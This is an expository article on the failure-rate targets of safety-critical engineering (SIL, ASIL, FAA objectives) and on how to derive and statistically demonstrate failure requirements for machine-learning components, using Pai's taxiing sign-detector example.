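# Achievable failure rates of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

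## The failure rates that safety engineering requires and those that learned components show

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, or damage property or the environment. Examples are flight controls, railway signalling, reactor shutdown systems and car brakes. Engineers design these systems to meet numerical limits on how often dangerous failures may happen, and in some industries serious accidents are very rare. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites airline figures for 2022 that imply a person could take one flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

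A learned component is a part of a safety-critical system whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build a pedestrian detector, developers collect and label images, then run an algorithm that adjusts the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network until it makes few errors on those images. Developers now use learned components in cars, drones, medical imaging and mobile robots, largely because nobody knows how to write rules that describe what a pedestrian looks like. The error rates of these components are high by the standards of the engineering around them. A good image classifier is wrong on a few inputs in a hundred or a thousand, while the strictest safety targets allow one dangerous failure in a hundred million or a billion hours. The first rate is per input and the second is per hour, and this mismatch causes much of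 the difficulty in judging a learned component.

### How severity sets the target

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. They agree with regulators and the public on what level of risk is tolerable in a given use, then design the system to bring the risk below that level rather than to zero. The tolerable level depends on context. For example, it differs between an aircraft in commercial service and the same aircraft in military service. Within one context, failures that can cause more severe harm must be rarer.

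Safety engineering uses two measures of how often a component fails dangerously. The failure probability per demand is the chance that the component gives a dangerous wrong output on any one occasion when the system needs it. This measure suits functions that are needed only occasionally, such as closing a valve when pressure in a tank rises too far. The failure rate per hour is the expected number of dangerous failures in an hour of operation, and it suits functions that run continuously, such as steering. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems, uses both. According to a summary by the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the dividing line between them is one demand a year.

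The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a range of tolerable values. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the ranges per demand and the corresponding risk reduction, and a poster by the instrument maker PR electronics gives the ranges for both modes.

| Class | Failure probability per demand | Risk reduction factor | Failure rate per hour |
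|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shut-off valve at SIL 2 fails to act between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands, so it makes the accident it guards against 100 to 1,000 times rarer. The per-demand and per-hour columns differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the number of hours in a year (8,760), so they permit roughly the same number of accidents for a function that the system needs about once a year. This equivalence does not hold for a function that the system needs many times an hour, and comparing figures between the columns requires knowing how often the demand arises.

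According to the National Academies, traffic lights at a crossing might need SIL 1 and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft SIL 4. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024), a paper on why image test sets are unreliable, lists several limits from other fields: in the United Kingdom, a reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people should have a probability below 10⁻⁷ a year, and the risk of death for workers in large industrial plants should not exceed 10⁻³ a year, with 10⁻⁶ as the aim.

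Carmakers work to ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three judgements the standard starts from: severity (how bad the injury could be), exposure (how probable the driving situation is) and controllability (how well a driver could still avert the harm). A hazard that could cause life-threatening injury in a common situation, and that the driver can hardly control, gets the highest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D. Each step down on any of the three scales lowers the class by a letter until no class remains. Unintended airbag deployment falls under ASIL D, and a failed brake light under ASIL B.

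Texas Instruments (2020) gives the maximum hardware failure rate as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. One FIT is one failure in a billion hours, so ASIL D allows about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A worked example in In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* assumes that a car operates for 9,500 hours over its useful life. Over that time, the ASIL D limit corresponds to roughly one failure in every ten thousand cars.

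Aviation has the most explicit scale of acceptable failure rates. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, every failure condition has a severity class. The class sets the highest acceptable average probability per flight hour, called the quantitative safety objective.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
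|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ |

European practice is similar. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites the same two endpoints from the European special condition for vertical take-off aircraft: 10⁻³ for minor failures and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones.

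The objective in the bottom line of the table applies to a failure condition of the whole aeroplane, not to a single part, and the FAA's guidance rules out designs in which one failure alone is catastrophic. Designers reach 10⁻⁹ by building systems in which several failures must coincide to cause the condition. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present with a probability of one in 1,000, and a second fault that must also occur has a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. If the two faults are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA treats the figures in the table as guidelines. A calculation that meets them is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough, and the agency does not require a calculation for minor failures.

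### Rates for hardware, development rigour for software

These numbers fit physical parts best. Electronic parts all fail eventually, at unpredictable times, and engineers can estimate a failure rate from long records of such failures. The hourly figure in ISO 26262 covers only these random hardware failures, as the title of *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) indicates. Design mistakes instead cause systematic failures, which Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* describes as having a definite cause and being removable only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. Software does not wear out, so its failures are all systematic.

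Aviation therefore does not give conventional software a failure rate. The FAA reasons that engineers can test every state of a simple device and correct what they find, but cannot do so for a system with complex functions, either because nobody can list all the states or because there are too many tests to run. It instead accepts development assurance, in which the developer writes down the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, verifies that the design meets them, and documents each step. The severity of a possible malfunction determines how rigorous this work must be. The software guideline DO-178, to which the FAA refers, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Meeting level A shows that the developer worked carefully, but it does not amount to a claim that the program fails less than once in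 a billion hours.

A learned component is also software, and a trained network normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so its errors are systematic in the sense above. It can still have a meaningful failure rate because the inputs it receives in operation depend on chance. The rate is how often it receives an input that it gets dangerously wrong. A rate for ordinary software could be defined in the same way, but aviation regulators chose not to rely on one. Requiring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from a neural network therefore departs from how they treat every other program on the aircraft.

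Learned components are required to meet numerical failure rates because they cannot supply the evidence that excuses ordinary software from this requirement. Development assurance compares a design with its requirements, but for a learned component, the National Academies observe, the specification is the set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete, since nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, and engineers do not know how to state formally what it means for an image to contain a car. Inspecting the network's internals does not reveal gaps in what it has learned. Mathematical proofs of its behaviour exist for narrow classes of disturbance and do not extend to large networks. The committee concludes that verification has to rely on testing, which yields an error frequency.

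Automotive standards now partly account for this. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 was not designed for the performance limits of AI components, and that two later documents fill the gap: ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when every part works as intended but the function is not good enough, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles. Their example is a hands-off driving feature that should engage only on suitable roads. The analysis under ISO 26262 gives the feature no safety class because the driver remains responsible. But a perception model that mistakes an unsuitable road for a suitable one can engage the feature where the driver needs to steer, without any hardware or software fault. An analysis under ISO 21448 identifies this as a hazard that could cause severe injury. ISO 21448 bases acceptance on principles such as a risk no greater than that of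 a competent human driver, and developers derive measurable targets for simulation and road tests from these principles.

### The comparison with ImageNet

The best-known statement of the gap is in the summary of the National Academies' report. The committee wrote that the best computer vision algorithm classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model must name the object in a photograph, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. According to the report, existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. In the first chapter, the committee compares an error rate of 5 percent with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". In October 2025 the committee's chair, George Pappas, repeated the contrast to Frueh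 (2025) for *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, a feature on the Academies' website.

The committee's figure of 97.0 percent needs correcting because it is the top-5 accuracy of the largest model in *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019). Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. When only the first guess counts (top-1 accuracy), the same model reaches 84.3 percent. A car that must decide whether to brake acts on one interpretation of the scene, so top-1 accuracy is the closer analogue, and the error rate is 15.7 percent instead of 3.0. The 2019 result was also no longer the best in 2025; Goldman and Tsotsos cite a top-5 accuracy of about 99 percent. These corrections do not change the size of the gap much. Compared with 10⁻⁹, an error rate of 1 percent is too high by a factor of 10 million, 3 percent by a factor of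 30 million and 15.7 percent by a factor of about 160 million.

A more serious problem is that ImageNet measures errors per image, while the safety target is in dangerous failures per hour. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a classifier with 3 percent error would get more than 1,000 of them wrong, so the benchmark figure understates the problem. However, most of those errors would do no harm. Goldman and Tsotsos note that many of a self-driving car's misclassifications would not be catastrophic, and that other subsystems could catch some of them. ImageNet also gives confusing two breeds of dog the same weight as failing to see a person. The ratio of 30 million between the two figures therefore does not measure how far a given component is from its target, and it could be too high or too low.

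Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where people are at risk. A detector that is right on 99.9 percent of all images can still be wrong on most images of a rare kind, such as people in wheelchairs at dusk. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs met in use and those on which developers trained or tested the model, adds further uncertainty. An error rate measured on benchmark photographs may not hold for what a lorry's camera records in fog, because the benchmark is not a random sample of those images.

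The comparison is also imprecise about what safety standards require. The committee's first chapter connects failure rates below 10⁻⁹ with IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software. But the strictest class in IEC 61508 covers rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the committee's figure is below the standard's range. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ applies to catastrophic conditions of the whole aircraft. Many functions have far milder targets. For a SIL 1 protective function that is needed less than once a year, a learned component would have to fail on fewer than one demand in ten, which some models could plausibly achieve.

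The committee's remaining claim is still substantial, but it is a judgement. The committee gave three reasons to expect that no method will make a learned component's failure rate low enough: training minimises average error and so favours common cases over rare ones, training data never include everything a system will meet, and a model has difficulty recognising inputs its training did not prepare it for. It did not convert a component's errors into a failure rate per hour and show that no method could lower that rate enough. The word "alone" also matters, because the committee expects engineers to reach the target by system design, with radar and lidar beside the camera, fault detectors, and components that report their own uncertainty. Its assessment describes practice at the end of 2024.

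### The remedies, and what "levelling off" can mean

Attempts to narrow this gap at the component level commonly use four methods. Robustness training uses disturbed or deliberately manipulated inputs to train a model, so that similar disturbances in use do not change its answer. Selective classification lets a model decline doubtful inputs. The share it answers is the acceptance rate, and the system needs a fallback for the rest, such as braking or handing over to a person. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. The developer tunes the size of the set on separate data so that it contains the true answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Runtime monitoring adds a separate check on the model's inputs, internal activity or outputs during operation. The check triggers the fallback when it detects a sign of trouble, such as the vehicle leaving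 its operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and so on in which it is meant to work. The result that matters to a safety engineer is the residual failure rate, the rate of dangerous failures that remain after the safeguard has acted.

All four methods seem to help by a limited factor and then level off. This overall pattern is an inference from separate literatures. The National Academies committee, for example, discusses the limits one at a time. On RobustBench, a benchmark for deliberately manipulated images, the best models had not got much above 70 percent accuracy. A detector that uses machine learning to decide whether a car is inside its operational design domain makes errors of its own. Novelty detection can miss a new kind of object if it differs from known ones in a respect that never varied in the training data. These findings concern different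 models, data and measures, and the committee does not track one component's failure rate across all the methods.

"Levelling off" can also describe three different situations. A simple formula helps to keep them apart. Suppose the true failure rate after an amount of effort n (training data, computing power, extra safeguards) is

e(n) = a + b · n⁻ᶜ

where a, b and c are constants, b and c are positive, and a is zero or more. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards nothing and e(n) approaches a.

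If a is greater than zero, the method has a floor, a failure rate that no amount of added effort can get it below. The clearest cause is missing information. If one in 10,000 night-time images of a pedestrian contains no usable trace of the person, a detector that must give an answer from that image alone will get some of those cases wrong, however it is trained. To get below the floor, a designer has to change something outside the method, for example by adding a sensor that works in the dark.

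If a is zero and c is small, the method shows a slow decline, in which the error rate keeps falling but too slowly to reach the target in practice. In Tan and Le's models, for example, the computation per image rises by a factor of about 95 from the smallest to the largest, while the top-5 error falls from 6.7 to 3.0 percent, a factor of 2.2. If the same relation held indefinitely, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would take about 10⁴² times the computation of the largest model. An extrapolation that long from one family of models is unreliable, but it shows how the target can be out of practical reach even when the error rate has no floor.

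A demonstration limit is the lowest failure rate that the available tests can establish, whatever the true rate is. For example, ImageNet's test set has 100,000 images. If a model classified all of them correctly, and they were a random sample of the images it would receive in use, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that its error probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per image. Even if the true value were 10⁻⁹, this test could not show it. More training would not change that limit, but more test data or a different form of argument might.

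Readers cannot tell from a flat stretch in a published curve which of the three causes produced it. For example, if one test label in a hundred is wrong, a perfect model will score an error of about 1 percent, and the curve will flatten there as if the method had reached a floor. A designer who takes this for a real floor may buy another sensor when the labels needed checking.

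## Deriving a requirement for the model from a target for the system

Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ and its less strict limits apply to failure conditions of a whole aircraft, but the people who train a detector need a figure for the detector's own errors. To derive that figure, safety engineers decide how severe the failure would be, trace which parts could cause it, give each part a share of the permitted probability, and work out how many wrong outputs of the model amount to one failure of its part. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies these steps to a system that warns pilots while an aircraft is taxiing. In that example, a detector that misses the object in one image out of ten appears good enough for a limit of one failure in 5,000. Most of the difference between those two rates depends on one assumption about how the detector's errors are distributed.

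### A budget for missed signs

Airports put up No Entry signs where aircraft must not taxi. Pai's example, adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, is a system that detects these signs. A camera on the aircraft films the ground ahead, a neural network checks each image for a sign, and a simple rule combines the results from several images. If the rule confirms a sign, a controller alerts the crew. The system can also brake on its own, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

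If the alert fails to come, the aircraft might enter a taxiway in the wrong direction or roll onto a road. However, the pilots also watch for signs themselves, so the alert matters only if something distracts them. In the hazard assessment, engineers therefore rate the failure as minor, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, the least strict on the FAA's scale. The target would probably be stricter if the crew relied on the system to stop the aircraft.

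The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that branches down from the failure condition to the events that can cause it. Here those events include a fault in the warning display, a hardware failure, and the learned component failing to confirm a sign that is there. An average flight lasts four hours, so the objective permits 4 × 10⁻³ per flight in total. The case study assigns a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to missed signs. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so the limit for each encounter with a sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, although Pai states this figure per taxi operation.

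### From missed signs to missed images

The aircraft's speed determines how many images the system can use. Detection has to start 85 metres from the sign. At 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot needs to react and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, during which the network processes twelve images.

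The rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. The component therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more. Suppose that the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, and that the outcome for one image has no bearing on the outcome for the others. The probability of missing the sign is then a binomial sum:

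P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are missed. With p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. With p = 0.124, the sum is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, the whole budget. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network has to find the sign in at least 90 percent of the test images that contain one.

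The sum is very sensitive to p because its largest term contains p to the seventh power. Halving p from 0.1 to 0.05 makes a missed sign about 100 times rarer. If the rule required only five images to confirm a sign, the network could miss the sign in up to about 17 percent of images, and if it required seven, up to about 8 percent. But a lower threshold makes it easier for false detections to confirm a sign that does not exist. Pai assumes that nothing in the scene resembles a sign, and admits that leaving out false detections makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

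### Images missed together

A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand would fall in the SIL 3 range of IEC 61508, and many detectors could find a sign in 90 percent of images. The formula combines twelve images to get a reliable component from a mediocre model, but its seventh power is correct only if the network's misses are independent from one image to the next. The twelve images come from little more than a second of taxiing, and the last shows the same sign in the same light, from nearly the same angle and less than a third larger than in the first. If low sun or dirt hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next.

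The assumption that the images are independent gives absurd results if taken literally. A camera and network that ran three times as fast would deliver 36 images in the same 1.2 seconds. The table shows the probability of missing a sign for p = 0.1, first if the images are independent, and then if there is one sign in 1,000 that the network misses in every image.

| Images | Needed to confirm | All images independent | One sign in 1,000 always missed |
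|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻³ |
| 24 | 12 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 36 | 18 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

If the images were independent, a faster camera would be enough to bring the failure rate of a detector that is wrong one time in ten below aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. But the values in the last column have a lower limit if some signs stay invisible to the network throughout the approach. If the share of such signs is s, the probability of a miss is s plus the binomial sum for the other signs, and more images reduce only the second term. With s = 10⁻³, the failure probability is at least 10⁻³, five times the budget. At two signs in a four-hour flight, that is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, half of what the objective allows for all causes together.

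The average miss rate is almost no help in estimating s. To stay within the budget at p = 0.1, the network may persistently miss at most about one sign in 6,700, and these signs raise the average miss rate by roughly 0.0001. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent test images would estimate the average to within 0.012, which is about 100 times that increase.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, which violates the binomial model's assumption of independence. He defends using the model on the grounds that it sets the requirements and does not verify them. Developers must test the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences against every requirement, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. He also argues that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. He therefore considers the requirements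 to meet the safety objective by construction.

The defence holds for the complete list. A component that passes a direct test of the limit per sign is good enough, regardless of how its developers arrived at the figure of 0.1. But the safety argument then depends entirely on the direct test, and the figure per image adds little. A network with an average miss rate of 0.1 could miss up to 17 percent of signs if its errors fell seven at a time on the same approaches. A network that always overlooked the sign in the four most distant images and found it in the other eight would miss the sign in a third of all images but never miss a sign altogether. The requirement of 0.1 is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the target. The comparison with the best and worst cases does not help, because it shows only that some patterns of error are worse than random ones.

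The figure is still useful as a development goal, because without it the training team might wrongly take 10⁻⁴ from the fault tree as the required miss rate per image. A safer specification would also limit the share of signs that the network misses persistently. Testing that limit requires many separate approaches to signs, since extra images of the same approach add little evidence.

### Whether a deterministic model has a failure probability

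The derivation also assumes that it makes sense to give a neural network a failure probability. Aviation engineers disagree about this. In August 2023, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, was then drafting guidance on machine learning, and its members were divided over whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates. That month, in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) asked a system safety mailing list for arguments on the question. Pai wrote that the positions were the same ones engineers take on conventional software. He also thought that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) contradicted itself by accepting failure rates for learned models while rejecting them for software.

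The argument against assigning a trained network a failure probability is that the network is deterministic (the same image always gets the same answer), so its errors are as permanent as bugs in a program. On this view, a safety function either meets its requirement or has a defect that the developers must remove. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) interpreted the functional-safety standards of the time as not allowing any design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. They still proposed a measured rate of dangerous failures as one of five ways to bring learned components into line with those standards.

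A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, but some descriptions of the problem confuse matters by calling the models themselves random. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), an opinion piece by a functional-safety architect, contrasts learned models with software that gives the same output for the same input.

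Pai locates the randomness in the inputs and defines the failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x), over all inputs x

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in operation, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a detector fails whenever the sun is low behind the sign and works in all other conditions. Its failure probability is 0.02 at an airport where 2 percent of approaches happen in such light, and 0.1 at an airport where 10 percent do. The failure probability therefore depends on where and when the model is used, as well as on the model itself. It stays constant only as long as the mix of inputs does, as Pai notes, so a developer has to specify the operational design domain carefully for the figure to be meaningful.

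A probability of this kind also hides whether the failures recur on the same inputs, which a hardware failure rate usually does not. If a network misses one sign in 1,000 across all airports, the misses may be concentrated on a few signs, and a crew that passes one of those signs every morning will get no alert every morning. If the same number of misses were spread evenly over the fleet, the average would be the same, but a crew could predict little from its own experience about where the next miss would occur.

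The definition answers the objection that deterministic models cannot have failure probabilities, but it does not remove the inconsistency that Pai saw in EASA's position, since the same sum would give a failure probability to any program with a bug. His own fault tree follows the recommended practice of leaving out programming errors in the controller and the warning system, yet it includes the network's errors and assigns them a number. The best justification for treating them differently is the practical one that developers of conventional software have to correct a known error before release, whereas developers of a detector release it knowing that it will miss some signs, so somebody has to judge whether it misses few enough.

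### Which errors to count

Other critics accept failure probabilities but object to measuring them at the component, because most of a detector's errors do no harm. In the braking example, the system still confirms a sign when the network misses up to six of its twelve images. Even a missed sign leads to an incursion only if the crew overlooks it too. An error rate that weights all errors equally may therefore rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose that detector A misses 15 percent of images at random, while detector B misses only 1 percent, made up of every image of 1 percent of the signs. Detector A then fails to confirm about 7 signs in 10,000 and detector B 100 in 10,000, although A misses fifteen times as many images.

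The harm an error causes also depends on the surrounding system. A false detection is a nuisance to the crew if the detector only triggers an alert, but if the detector controls the brakes, it can stop an aircraft abruptly in front of another one. A supplier who sells the detector for both uses cannot state a single dangerous failure rate for it.

Engineers still need a figure for the component because they have to choose and test it before the rest of the system exists. An accident rate for the complete aircraft would come too late to guide that work. The objection is strongest against error rates per image and much weaker against a rate for the event in the fault tree, which here is a missed sign per approach. That rate already accounts for the confirmation rule but not for the pilot. Multiplying it by the chance that the crew is distracted would understate the risk if both failures can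 share a cause, such as low sun that dazzles the crew and the camera at once.

### What current guidance asks for

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, comes closest to Pai's procedure. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA asks applicants to list the ways the learned component can fail and to choose performance measures that yield a conservative probability for each. Applicants should add margins for the difference between errors on the development data and errors in operation, then analyse how later processing, such as a confirmation rule, changes the result. In a footnote, EASA concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs further investigation.

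EASA also addresses part of what the binomial model leaves out. It warns that the error estimates are averages and suggests looking for regions of the operational design domain where errors are concentrated. In Pai's example, this would mean searching for the types of sign, weather and light that make the network fail throughout an approach. For duplicated components, EASA wants applicants to check that errors are uncorrelated, and the same check would make sense for successive images. Christensen (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, reports criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

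EASA does not currently accept learned components at the two highest development assurance levels, A and B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. This roughly restricts them to functions with objectives of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less strict. A learned component in European aviation therefore does not yet have to meet the 10⁻⁹ figure from the National Academies' comparison on its own. Research already extends to level A systems, as in the FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026).

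The 2024 guidance is not binding, but EASA is basing its rules on it. The agency published a first proposal in November 2025. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal limits how critical AI systems may be at first and rules out continued learning in safety-related ones. Public comments closed in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the guidance in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

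The committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has not finished its document, which SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. The first issue covers models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. The committee released a draft for consultation in August 2025 and planned to publish in June 2026, according to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE now aims for 31 December 2026 and expects to add supporting material and use cases by mid-2027. Pai says parts of his method have informed the committee's work. It is not yet known whether the final text will assign failure rates to learned models.

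Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, which was published in late 2024. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a set of slides from June, lists the 2024 edition as current, alongside a draft of ISO 22440 on functional safety and AI systems. According to Embedded Computing Design, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define the conditions in which the AI element is safe, show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving, document the quality and origin of the training data, and provide evidence that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions. A carmaker that follows it therefore has to support its safety case with measurements of the component's performance, and a benchmark error rate is not enough.

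## Measuring a low failure rate

Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000, and its developers can confirm that it meets this limit only by testing the finished component on separate approaches to signs. About 15,000 approaches without a miss would be enough, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. The equivalent test for aviation's strictest limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would take three billion hours. Both test lengths come from the same short calculation, which gives the demonstration limit of a test without failures.

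### How many tests a limit requires

Suppose that a component fails on each demand with probability p, and that the outcome of one demand has no bearing on the others. The probability that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see such a run can rule out any value of p that would have made the run very unlikely. If they draw the line at 5 percent, the highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

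(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. After n failure-free demands, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule also works for a failure rate per hour, with hours in place of demands.

| Limit | Failure-free tests needed | Time on one machine, at one test an hour | Time on 1,000 machines |
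|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These numbers assume that the component doesn't fail during the test. If it fails once, the testers need 4.7/p demands in total, and if it fails twice, they need 6.3/p. A component that only just meets its limit has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3/p demands without a failure. If its true failure probability is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 percent. For a 95 percent chance, its failure probability has to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

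Some formulas are far more demanding than the 3/n rule. One of them, Hoeffding's inequality, lies behind Pai's figure of about 26,400 images for estimating the detector's average miss rate to within 0.012, a tolerance he sets at half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. The inequality gives the number of independent samples as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerance and δ is the accepted probability that the measured rate is further off than that. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 10⁻³, the result is 26,393 images. The inequality is distribution-free: it holds for any bounded quantity, however its values are spread. It therefore has to allow for the largest possible variance, that of an event that happens half the time. Pai calls the resulting number a pessimistic worst case and suggests the normal approximation as an alternative. For a miss rate near 0.1, that approximation requires only about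 6,800 images.

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more extra tests at low failure rates, because the number of tests it requires is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, testers need 30,000 failure-free demands under the 3/n rule but 150 million under the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the 3/n rule makes no assumption about the mix of inputs. It requires fewer tests because it uses the facts that each test either passes or fails and that none failed.

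### Why testing cannot reach the strictest limits

Two papers on conventional software used calculations of this kind to argue that nobody can establish a failure rate near 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA pointed out that the tests would take thousands of years or more, even with many copies running in parallel. They also considered two ways around the problem. The first is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failures that developers find and correct, then extends it, but nobody can check whether the curve still holds at such low rates. The second is to combine several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. Confirming this takes about as much testing as the combined system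 would.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much confidence a reasonable observer should have in a program after a failure-free test. If the observer initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees the program run for t hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, and a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours. An observer who wants to claim more after a shorter test must have had strong grounds for confidence beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that experience with earlier products, a careful development process or formal proof could provide grounds that strong.

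Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires nearly 100 deaths. Larger commercial fleets can drive the required miles in less time.

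These arguments concern how low a failure rate can be demonstrated, and do not imply that any given system fails often. They are weaker for a component that classifies single images than for a whole vehicle, because a computer can test the component faster than real time. At 1,000 images a second, one machine would process three billion images in 35 days. It is harder to find three billion images that are independent, correctly labelled and typical of what the component will receive in use.

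### Why a large test can be worth less than its size

A car's camera records 36,000 images in an hour but may pass only a few dozen distinct scenes. If testers counted each image as an independent test, one hour without an error would seem to limit the error probability to 8 × 10⁻⁵ per image. Statisticians correct for such repetition by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per scene and r is the correlation between their outcomes. Pai's system uses twelve images per approach, so m is 12. Its 30,000 images from 2,500 approaches then count as about 4,600 independent images if r is 0.5, and as 2,500 if r is 1.

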